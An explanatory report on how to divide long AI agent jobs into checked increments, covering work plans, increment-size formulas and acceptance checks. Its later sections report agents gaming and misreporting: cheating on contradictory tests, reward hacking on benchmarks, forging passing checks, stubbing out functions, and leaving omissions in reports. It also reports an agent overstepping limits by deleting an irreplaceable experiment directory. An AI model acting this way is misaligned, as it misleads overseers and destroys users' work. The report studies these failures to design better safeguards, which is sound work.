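The advantage of slices shrinks as the feature that reveals the problem comes later in the order, and disappears if that feature is tenth. Moving delivery options from fifth place to second would cut the delay from 19 cells to 7, which is the reason to build risky features early. Real cells differ in size and overlap, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict how much a team would save.

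### Contract tests and simulated neighbours

A test within one layer, such as the one for the whole-euro column, can narrow this gap. A contract test checks one part of the system against its written specification without running the rest. For customer accounts, a small program can replace the missing server logic, create a customer with only an e-mail address, and read the record back. If the agent runs this test straight after cell 1, it finds the mandatory address three cells sooner than with the end-to-end check in the slice plan.

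If the agent instead runs the contract tests at the end of each layer, and they catch every mistake, the average delay falls to 4.5 cells, which is three times the slice plan's 1.5 cells rather than ten times. Good contract tests can therefore remove most of the difference in the 40-cell calculation, which comes from leaving the layers untested.

They can do so only if the contract is right. If its author also believed that every customer must have an address, every layer could pass its tests, just as the misread 10% discount passed its tests. An opinion piece from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that a failure is harder to diagnose when an agent has faithfully carried out a faulty specification, and recommends having a different agent look for contradictions and missing cases before the work begins. End-to-end tests can rest on the same false belief, but a person at least sees a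 working product, which makes the error easier to notice.

Testing against a simulated component has a similar weakness. A developer can build a screen before the server exists by connecting it to a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. If the mock behaves differently from the real server, the screen can pass its tests and still fail with the server. A mock that was accurate at first can also become outdated if the server changes.

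Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Among changes to tests, 36% of those that agents wrote or co-wrote added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The study didn't measure how many faults the mocks hid, and agents may have worked on different kinds of code than people did. Still, if the plan relies on mocks, somebody should run the same tests against the real part as soon as it exists.

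### When layers are the better cut

Designing one layer for the whole job lets an agent see what the features have in common. For example, order history, refunds and the sales report all need the price the customer paid, which may differ from the current price. An agent that designs the ten tables together is likely to notice this. One that builds slices may link each order to the product's current price, then have to change the table and the existing orders when it reaches refunds. These rewrites take work and can introduce new faults, and over many increments the additions may also make the overall design worse. Making the shared decisions first avoids only the rewrites that somebody foresaw.

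Layers also suit jobs where every feature needs the same large base. If the base takes 20 of the 40 cells and each of the ten features needs only two more, one for logic and one for a screen, the first slice is ready after cell 22 and the first screen in a layer plan is ready after cell 31. A mistake in cell 1 goes unchecked for 21 cells with slices and 30 with layers, so slices have a much smaller advantage here. A database engine is like this if no query can be trusted until storage and crash recovery work. The agent would do better to divide the base itself into parts with their own tests.

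Stable interfaces also favour layers, because agents can build both sides of an interface at once if it is unlikely to change. Lu and colleagues had success building websites in layers. In their system, a planning agent specifies the pages, the data and the requests, down to the type of each value. One agent then builds the server side and describes its interface, and another builds the pages on top. This system passed 77.8% of server tests, against 39.6% for the next best agent using the same model. It also led on page tests (64.7% to 56.0%) and database tests (77.9% to 72.5%).

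Another difference, besides the order of work, was that the server agent could test its layer before any page existed. It had a tool that sent a request to the unfinished site and returned the response and any error messages. The score on server tests fell from 77.8% to 57.9% without the tool, and to 61.4% when a single agent replaced the team. Lu and colleagues didn't try a version that built one feature at a time, so their results show that a layered plan with early tests can work well, but not that it works better than slices.

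Software with a layered architecture doesn't need a layer-by-layer plan. The architecture determines which parts of the code may use which others, not the order in which an agent builds them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which an agent wrote all the code. According to a summary with the same title, automated tests enforced a fixed chain of dependencies from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top. An agent can follow such rules and still build each feature through all the layers.

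### Jobs that do not divide by feature

Many long jobs add no features, but a planner can still look for points where something is complete and a checker can test it.

**Data migrations** can be split into batches of records. If the shop must move 200,000 orders to a new database, the agent can start with a thousand that include the awkward cases, such as cancelled orders and names in other alphabets. A program then compares the two databases field by field and checks that the number of orders and the total revenue agree. The shop keeps using the old database until every batch has passed, so the agent can delete a faulty batch from the new database and copy it again. The agent also needs a way to copy orders that arrive during the migration.

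**Refactoring** changes how code is organised without changing what it does. Each increment is one small reorganisation, and its acceptance check is mostly a regression check, which detects changes only in behaviour that the tests cover. If there are few tests, the agent should first write some that record what the program does now, including behaviour that looks odd, since other software may depend on it.

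**Proofs** divide into lemmas, which are smaller results that together imply the theorem. The rest of the proof can use a lemma without depending on how it was proved. In Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then checks the rest of the argument but warns that it is incomplete. An agent can therefore first confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, then prove them one at a time, starting with the most doubtful. The first check will pass even if a lemma is false, and the agent will find out only when it fails to prove that lemma.

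**Research** can be divided into results that someone else can reproduce. To study whether product reviews increase sales, an agent might first recalculate last year's known revenue from the raw order data. If the figure is wrong, the agent has found a problem with the data or the code before drawing any conclusions. It could then compare products before and after their first review, then look for other explanations, such as advertising. Each increment is complete when a checker can run the analysis from the raw data and get the same answer. The check must not depend on whether the answer is the one the researchers hoped for. A reproducible result can still be wrong if the method is poor.

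### Translating an existing program

Translating a program into another programming language has an advantage over most jobs, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Two projects from 2026 used this advantage but divided the work differently.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the translation of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, whose Claude models did the translation, and decided against replacing Bun piece by piece because that would have required temporary code. The work went through these stages:

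1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also worked out when the program should release each piece of memory, which Rust needs to know.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two looked for errors and one made corrections.
3. Agents repeated this process on all 1,448 files.
4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time.
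5. They got the program to start, then worked through its commands, such as those for building a project and running tests.
6. They worked through the failing test files in batches of about 100, then fixed the remaining failures on each of six platforms.

The first half of this resembles a layer-by-layer plan. Sumner writes that after the agents had translated every file, "absolutely none of it worked yet." Each file was still a checked increment, because two reviewers compared it with the original. From the fifth stage, the agents divided the job by externally observable behaviour.

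Bun's existing tests, which served as the reference, were written in TypeScript and ran Bun from outside, so they also worked on the Rust version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the Rust version after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms and the agents had skipped or deleted none.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. One came from a forgotten placeholder, a block size that an agent had set to 64 instead of the original 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. Earlier, when Sumner told the agents to get every package to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

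Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, took a more gradual approach to translating part of Ladybird, a web browser written in C++, into Rust. Kling chose a fairly self-contained part of its JavaScript engine and directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts, which produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Ladybird (2026) lists the translated parts, which form a pipeline that reads JavaScript code, builds a tree of its structure and produces bytecode, the instructions that the engine runs.

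The new pipeline had to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old one. Kling checked this with 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and also browsed the web with both pipelines running side by side. The trees had to match too, which helps locate faults. If the trees differ, the fault is in the code that reads JavaScript or builds the tree, and if only the bytecode differs, it is in a later stage. A translator can therefore check each stage of such a pipeline almost as soon as it exists, without waiting for a complete slice.

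Kling found no regressions in either set of tests. Bun's 19 regressions were found even though all its own tests passed, so the two counts measure different things. Bun was also a much larger job, and neither project tried the other's approach.

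## How large an increment should be

After finding where a job can be divided, a planner must decide how much work to leave between checks. Short increments limit how much work a single mistake can spoil, but they require more checks, and each check takes time and money. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the best increment size.

### What ten checks gain over one

Under the *p*ⁿ model, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job in 37% of runs. Dividing the job into ten increments of ten steps improves this rate if work that fails a check is redone. The division alone doesn't change the rate, because (0.99¹⁰)¹⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰.

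Suppose an agent has a 36.6% chance of completing a job in one attempt. If a perfect check runs only at the end and the agent can start over once, the chance of success rises to 1 − (1 − 0.366)², or 60%. If the job is split into ten increments, each with a perfect check and one retry, an increment succeeds on the first attempt 90.4% of the time and within two attempts 99.1% of the time. All ten succeed in 0.991¹⁰ of runs, or 91%.

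Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share *d* of faulty results, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the result after at most one retry is right with probability *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *q*. The right-hand column below uses *d* = 0.8.

| Plan for 100 steps, with one retry per check | Perfect check | Check that finds 80% of faulty results |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 37% |
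| One check at the end | 60% | 55% |
| Ten increments of 10 steps | 91% | 76% |
| A hundred increments of 1 step | 99% | 81% |

Ten increments also waste less work. With a perfect check, they take about 110 steps on average, including retries, compared with 163 when the job is checked only at the end. An agent that checks only at the end would need up to six attempts to exceed a 91% success rate, and would take about 255 steps on average.

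With the weaker check, most remaining failures come from faults it missed, and smaller increments do little to reduce those. Using a hundred increments instead of ten raises the success rate from 76% to 81%, while keeping ten and improving the check to catch 95% of faulty results raises it to 87%.

All these figures assume that a retry is independent of the attempt before it, which is often too optimistic. An agent that misread "10%" as "€10" will probably misread it again, and then the retry doesn't help.

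They also assume that the check never rejects good work. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, and a second rejection ends the job, the chance of success with ten increments and an otherwise perfect check falls from 91% to 82%. With one check at the end, it falls only from 60% to 57%, because there are fewer occasions for a false alarm. They also leave out faults that arise where two increments meet. A 1% chance of an unseen fault at each of the nine joins would reduce the 91% to 83%.

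### The size that wastes the least work

Suppose that a check costs as much as *C* steps, that faults come every *M* steps on average, and that the agent redoes a faulty increment from its beginning. An increment of *w* steps needs one check, which adds *C*/*w* to the cost of each step. It contains a fault with a probability of about *w*/*M*, and redoing it costs *w* steps, which adds about *w*/*M* per step. The overhead per step is therefore:

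*C*/*w* + *w*/*M*

The first term shrinks as increments grow, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −*C*/*w*² + 1/*M* = 0, so the overhead is least at *w* = √(*CM*). For *C* = 2 and *M* = 100, the best increment is about 14 steps. The overhead is then 28%, half from checks and half from repeated work.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version for a perfect check, which also counts the increments that fail more than once and the checks that the agent must then repeat. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, every useful step costs (1 + *C*/*w*) × (1 − ε)^(−*w*). With β = −ln(1 − ε), the best size is:

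*w* = ½ (√(*C*² + 4*C*/β) − *C*)

For the same numbers this gives 13 steps. The exact formula also shows how much a poor choice costs.

| Steps per increment | Cost of 100 useful steps, with *C* = 2 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 303 |
| 5 | 147 |
| 13 | 131 |
| 25 | 139 |
| 50 | 172 |
| 100 | 279 |

The curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. Doubling the best increment length raises the total by only about 6%, so a planner needs only rough estimates of *C* and *M*. But checking every step is even more wasteful here than checking once at the end.

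Increments should be longer when checks take more effort or agents are more reliable, but the best length grows only with the square root of either factor. It doubles if a check takes four times as much effort or if faults become four times as rare.

| Cost of a check (*C*) | Steps between faults (*M*) | Best size by √(*CM*) | Best size by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 14 | 13 |
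| 8 | 100 | 28 | 24 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 45 | 44 |
| 50 | 100 | 71 | 50 |

In the web shop, each feature took 30 steps. Checking a feature by starting a fresh copy of the shop, driving a browser through the checkout and repeating the earlier tests might take as much work as nine steps. With a fault every 100 steps, √(9 × 100) is 30, so one feature per increment is about right. If a better agent made a fault only every 1,000 steps, it would be best to run the same check after about three features.

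Zhao and colleagues tested the exact formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. The model got about 5% of the calculations wrong. A program checked the results perfectly, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively used the fewest calls in total, as the formula had predicted.

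In a further trial, they fixed the rule in advance and ran it on 100 new chains, with a check that used the equivalent of slightly less than one model call. Under the rule, they checked every four steps. Of these chains, 99 succeeded, compared with 51 of 100 in a separate set without checks. The checked chains used the equivalent of 25.2 calls on average, exactly as forecast. However, few real jobs have a perfect checker or steps as uniform as these.

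### Redoing less than the whole increment

J. W. Young published a version of the square-root rule in 1974 for large computers that save their state at intervals so they can restart after a crash. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) derive Young's interval as √(2 × average time between failures × time needed to save).

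The extra factor of 2 arises because a crash is detected immediately. On average it comes halfway through an interval, so the computer loses half an interval of work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) also covers silent errors, which go unnoticed until a verification runs. By then the computer has finished the whole interval, and all of that work is lost. An agent's mistakes are usually silent, which is why the formula for increments has no factor of 2.

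The factor of 2 returns if the agent can keep the good part of a faulty increment. For that, somebody has to find the first mistake and tell the agent exactly where it is, and the harness has to have saved every step. The agent then redoes only half the increment on average, and the best size rises to √(2*CM*), or 20 steps in the example.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) include that search in a model of how often an agent should ask a person to confirm its work. They had watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. If reading a step takes as long as redoing one, then reading up to the mistake and redoing the steps after it takes about as long as redoing the whole increment, so the best size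 is again √(*CM*).

In their model, each step can also have its own chance of error, so the checks need not be evenly spaced. In one example, the agent succeeds at five steps with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Once the first step is confirmed, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. A planner could use short increments for the refunds that go through an outside payment company and longer ones for wish lists.

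The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person worked both with intermediate checks at the times given by the model and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time to finish by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and accuracy, which isolates the effect of timing but leaves out much of what makes real agents hard to supervise. The model also assumes that people recognise a faulty result, but in 5 of the 40 earlier trials, people missed an error.

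### Where the formula goes wrong

The approximation √(*CM*) holds only when increments are short compared with the distance between faults. In the last row of the table of best sizes, a check takes as much work as 50 steps, and the approximation gives an increment of 71 steps. About half of all increments that long would contain a fault. The exact formula gives 50 steps.

Both versions also assume that a check takes the same time whatever the size of the increment. That is roughly true of a test suite, which takes as long to run after one changed line as after a thousand, but not of a reviewer who reads every change. If the time a check takes is proportional to the amount of work being checked, checking in small pieces takes no longer in total than checking everything at once, and Zhao and colleagues show that the best increment is then a single step. Most checks take some fixed time plus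 some that grows with the increment. Only the fixed part, such as starting the test shop or getting a busy person's attention, is a reason to make increments longer.

*M* should be the distance to the first mistake, not the average distance between mistakes, because errors come in clusters and one mistake fails an increment. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, the distance to the first mistake is about 33 steps and the average distance between mistakes is about 21, so using the average would make the increments too short.

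Error rates also vary from one part of a job to another, as Zhao and colleagues found even in their uniform calculations. They prove that if the chance of error always stays between two limits, whatever has happened before, the expected cost stays between the formula's values for those limits.

Each increment must also produce something an acceptance check can test. If the shortest end-to-end slice takes 30 steps, the planner can't follow a recommendation of 14 with end-to-end checks alone. It could add a contract test halfway through or accept the longer increment. Since the cost curve is so flat, the longer increment would often be better.

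### How much checking more often has helped

Agents don't check their work very often on their own. In the experiments in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents ran a recognisable checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns, or between one in 16 and one in 7. Whether this is too infrequent depends on how much effort a check takes. With *C* = 2 and *M* = 100, the formula also gives a check about every 14 steps.

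Checking work with further AI model calls can raise costs by up to 28.9 times on instruction-following tasks and 53.2 times on coding tasks, according to *Sherlock* (2025). The paper proposes a system that checks only selected steps, chooses a suitable checker for each, and lets the agent continue while a check is running. This saves waiting time, but the agent may have to discard the work it did in the meantime.

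*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compares two checking frequencies. An AI model judged an agent's work either when the agent declared itself finished or after every five steps. The tasks came from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, and VisualWebArena, where they use websites. The experiment also compared an ordinary judge with one that describes what success should look like before looking at the run.

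| Percentage of tasks solved | OSWorld | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary judge, at the end | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary judge, every 5 steps | 24.3 | 46.9 |
| Two-stage judge, at the end | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Two-stage judge, every 5 steps | 26.5 | 54.9 |

Checking every five steps helped in all four comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Using the better judge added about 8 points on VisualWebArena. This fits the retry arithmetic, where a stronger check helped more than dividing the task further. Neither schedule followed the structure of the task, so a judge that intervened after five steps might have been evaluating half-finished work.

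Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each problem depended on the answer to the one before. When the model did each chain in one call, it got the final answer right for 65 of them. When it did one problem per call, was given only the earlier answers that the problem depended on, and had each answer checked by an AI verifier, it got all 70 right. The divided version used about two and a half times as many input tokens. Because this version added both division and checking, the five extra correct answers can't be credited to either one alone.

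### One step at a time

The smallest possible increment is a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used increments of this size. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

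MAKER makes a fresh model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a written strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It must return the next move and the positions that result. Since there is no outside check on the answer, the system asks the same question several times and accepts the first answer to get *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability:

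*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, then with *k* = 2 the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 35%. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance rises to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3 with a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, and MAKER made every move correctly.

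This required at least three calls for every move, about the same as the 303 steps in the first row of the cost table. That many calls can be justified for a job that tolerates no errors in a million steps. Their theory also predicts that giving each call *m* moves instead of one multiplies the cost by roughly 1/*p*^(*m*−1), because two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match. At *p* = 0.99, that factor is 1.1 for ten moves, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000. By this estimate, very long increments are impractical, but increments of ten steps cost only slightly more than single steps. The million-move run used only one move per call.

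Voting also depends on errors being independent, and some were not. Certain moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce correlated errors, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Before it did so, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than expected by chance.

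The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The plan was known in advance and included in every prompt, every step was of the same kind, and two answers were either identical or different. Code for the web shop meets none of these conditions. Two correct versions of the discount rule may have almost no lines in common, so a program couldn't count votes by comparing text. Voting also favors the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If the model has only a 40% chance of reading an ambiguous instruction correctly, and its wrong readings all agree, voting with *k* = 3 reduces the chance of a right answer to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues present MAKER as a test of carrying out a plan and leave planning to future work.

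### Dividing one decision among several workers

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested several increment sizes on a task closer to office work, determining how VAT, a sales tax, applies to a sale. Each case required five decisions: what kind of goods or services were sold, which country's rules apply, which rate applies, whether the sale is exempt, and who must account for the tax. For some sales between countries, a "reverse charge" makes the buyer account for it instead of the seller. The test used 40 invented cases, and a fixed set of rules determined the correct answers.

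Every arrangement used the same model, tools and validation checks to make the five decisions. The arrangements differed in how many workers shared those decisions. Each worker was a separate agent with its own instructions. Each arrangement handled each case five times.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One worker makes all five decisions | 0.720 | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 0.830 | 14,590 |
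| Three workers | 0.830 | 13,591 |
| Five workers, one decision each | 0.770 | 15,845 |

Where the errors began suggests why medium-sized increments might be best. The single worker often went wrong early, when deciding which country's rules applied (23 of 56 faulty runs). With five workers, 39 of 46 faulty runs first went wrong at the last decision, where one worker with a narrow task had to combine records that others had written.

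Before seeing any results, Santos decided to claim that a middle size is best only if at least one middle arrangement was clearly better than both extremes. Neither middle arrangement met this standard. Two workers beat one by 11 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 21), but beat five by only 6 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 12.5). No difference remained statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple comparisons. Santos estimates that a proper test would need about 90 cases.

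The extra tokens may also explain part of the gain. Santos gave an ordinary single agent a longer prompt, with worked examples, so that it used nearly as many tokens as the two workers. It scored 0.765, 6.5 points lower than the two workers, but the interval for the difference again included zero. By the rule set in advance, the two workers' larger token budget could still explain any advantage they have.

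The pilot had 4,400 runs, most of which tested what happens when something breaks. In one test, the harness replaced the record of one decision with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker, by 48.5 with two or three, and by 46 with five. The validation checks tested form and consistency, so the false record usually passed, and later workers treated it as established. Workers replaced it in about 78% of cases, but often with another wrong answer or after others had already used it. Dividing work more finely creates more handovers, and the check at each one protects the next worker only if it tests the content.

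Another test forced a worker to time out and start again. The single wide worker then scored 0.880, the best result in the pilot, but used almost three times as many tokens as usual. Santos attributes this score to making several complete attempts and keeping one that passed validation. If so, retrying a whole job can sometimes improve results as much as dividing it.

The pilot varied the number of workers but not the frequency of checks, since the harness validated the record of every decision in all four arrangements. It also did not compare slices with layers. Its results are therefore relevant to how much one worker should handle at a time, but provide little evidence about how often somebody should check.

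### Longer runs are harder to search

The retry table assumes that a check finds the same share of faults in 100 steps as in ten, which is probably wrong for checkers that read an agent's record. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs in which agents searched for information, called software tools or dealt with customers. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of them. The paper then tested how well 20 AI models could reproduce the labels.

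The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Models tended to judge steps too favourably and often mistook harmless exploration for progress. As with the TRAVERSE benchmark, finding where a run first went wrong was harder than judging the work in general.

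Longer runs made this worse. On the longest quarter of runs from each source, accuracy on the first wrong step fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on individual steps fell by only 3.8 to 13.5 points. Even these runs were not long by current standards, since the longest group, the failed customer-service runs, averaged about 16 steps.

Longer runs may also come from harder tasks, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether cutting long runs into pieces would improve the models' performance. But if length itself is partly responsible, the case for increments is stronger than the retry table indicates. Suppose a check finds 80% of faulty results in a ten-step increment but only 60% in a 100-step job. With a single check at the end, the success rate is then 51% instead of 55%, compared with 76% for ten increments.

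## Writing an acceptance check that an agent cannot pass by accident or by shortcut

A check's detection rate, which the retry arithmetic assumed, depends on how the check is written. An agent can pass a poor check by accident if no test exercises the faulty behaviour. It can also take a shortcut and satisfy the tests without doing what the customer asked for.

### Which behaviour counts as done

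Suppose the next slice of the web shop is to "show how many of each product are left". Somebody must first decide when the number goes down. It could fall when a customer puts a product in the basket, but then people who never order can make the shop look sold out. It could instead fall when a customer places an order, but then two people can have the last mug in their baskets and only one can buy it. Suppose the owner chooses the second rule.

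A weak check might test only one case. A customer orders two mugs from a fresh copy of the shop that has five in stock, and the product page then shows three.

A stronger check starts from the same copy, which also has eight plates. A test program plays all the customers.

1. Customer A puts two mugs in the basket and closes the browser. Customer B still sees five mugs.
2. Customer B orders two mugs. After a restart of the shop, the page shows three mugs, the database holds 3, and there are still eight plates.
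3. Customer C tries to order four mugs. The page explains that there aren't enough, and the shop creates no order and takes no payment.
4. Customers C and D each order two mugs at the same moment. Exactly one order succeeds, and one mug is left.
5. Apart from the orders and stock changes in items 2 and 4, the shop's data is the same as before.
6. The tests for earlier slices still pass.

Suppose the agent's code lowers the count when mugs enter a basket and never raises it again. In the weak check, the count falls from five to three as the customer fills the basket and is still three after the order, so the slice passes. The slice fails the stronger check at item 1, because customer B sees three mugs instead of five.

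Another faulty version waits for the order, but reads the count and writes the new one as two separate operations. It passes the weak check and the first three items of the stronger one. At item 4, the code can read 3 for both orders, find each time that two mugs are available, and store 1 twice. The final count looks right even though the shop has sold four mugs and had only three, so item 4 also counts the orders. This fault depends on timing, so a single attempt can miss it. If the two orders collide in one attempt out of ten, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of exposing the fault at least once.

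The share of tests an agent passes is a poor measure of whether it has completed the task. Wang and colleagues gave an agent executable specifications and tested it on 200 tasks. It passed an average of 49.9% of the required tests but fully completed only 28 tasks.

### Who writes the check, and when

Someone other than the working agent should write the check, or at least approve it, before the work starts. Otherwise the agent can make the same mistake in both the code and the test, such as treating a 10% discount as €10 off, and the test will still pass.

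In *Agentic Agile-V*, Koch (2026) recommends turning the conversation with an agent into a short brief that states the aim, what is out of scope, the acceptance criteria and the evidence required. The conversation helps work out what somebody wants, but its record includes abandoned ideas and leaves some limits unstated. A person reviews the brief, and the agent works from it instead of the chat. For the stock slice, the brief would include the owner's rule about baskets and orders. Koch assembled the process from existing research and has not run a trial of it. In one of Anthropic's trials, a working agent and an evaluating agent negotiated the definition of done between themselves.

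The check needs testing too. It should fail on the shop before the work begins, since a check that already passes can't be testing the new behaviour. It should also fail on a few deliberately faulty versions, such as the two above, and pass on a correct one. Benchmark builders take similar precautions. For example, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) supplies a reference program for each task to show that a program can pass all the tests.

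A check can also be too strict. OpenAI found this problem in tests taken from real software projects. The tests were written to validate one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. For example, a check on stock levels that looks for the exact words "Only 3 left" would reject a page that shows "3 in stock", although the owner may accept either.

### What evidence to demand

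The easiest evidence for an agent to give is its own statement that the work is finished. That statement can leave out something important, and an overseer may not notice because nothing in it is false. If the agent can't reach the payment company's test service, it might skip the part of item 3 that looks for a payment and then truthfully report that every test it ran passed. An acceptance check should therefore list the tests that must run and count a missing result as a failure.

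Some agent reports are false. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check could expose it.

It is safer for the checker to produce the evidence itself. The harness can take the agent's code, build a fresh copy of the shop, run the tests there and keep the raw output. How much more evidence to require depends on how much harm a fault would do. Koch suggests a quick trial for a throwaway prototype. For anything that handles payments, Koch would require independent tests, a link from each requirement to its evidence, and formal approval by a person.

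### What the check must forbid

A run can produce the right result and still do damage along the way. Rahman and colleagues had AI models search their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, and the models flagged 65. That total is approximate, because the two judging models disagreed more about safety than about anything else. None of the flagged actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

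A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of these actions. Item 5 compares the data before and after the work, so nobody has to guess how the damage might happen. Listing what the agent may change is also easier than listing everything it must leave alone. For the stock slice, the list might contain the product table, the checkout code and the product page, and any other change would fail the check until a person approves it. Koch suggests limits that include no edits to unrelated files and no new outside software without a justification.

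A check that runs after a deletion can detect it but can't reverse it. The harness has to prevent actions that would cause irreversible harm. For example, the agent can work on a copy of the shop that contains invented customers, without having the passwords to the real shop.

### How often agents exploit tests

The tests belong on the list of things an agent may not change. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass a test by violating the request. It altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might expect the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by taking a shortcut, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

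On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real programs with many files, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated in only 2.9% of cases on short tasks that involved a single function and one wrong expected value.

These models are no longer current, and the rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. But checks that no honest solution can pass do occur in practice, because people make mistakes when they write them. If the stock check wrongly expected two mugs to remain instead of three, the owner would want the agent to report the error, not make the page show two.

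*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that agents could also do honestly, and tested seven frontier agents. It classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, or raising the measured score without doing the intended work. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found much lower exploit rates on multi-step tasks with tools, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero among 13 models. DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model trained without the same reinforcement learning, exploited only 0.6% of tasks, which suggests that such training can encourage exploits. Models with rates near zero did worse on harder versions of the tasks.

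The two sets of rates can't be compared directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, asks researchers to report how they decided what counted as an exploit, whether agents could inspect the tests, and whether closing the loophole stopped the behaviour. A low published rate therefore gives little assurance about a new job with a new check.

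SpecBench is closer to long, ordinary work. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues then ran hidden tests that used the same features together and added no new requirements. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones under each of three methods for organising its repeated attempts.

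The difference was larger for bigger programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor. The paper calls the whole difference reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent stored the answers to the visible tests, but others built features that worked separately but failed when combined, which could be an honest mistake. An overseer who reads only the visible test results would count both as successes.

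### How much protection helps

Separate checkers, protected tests and hidden tests can prevent many of these failures. ImpossibleBench measured several such protections, and the rates below are for tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

| Protection | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate without it | Cheating rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Single function | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
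| Stricter instructions | Many files | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Many files | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and call a person | Many files | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
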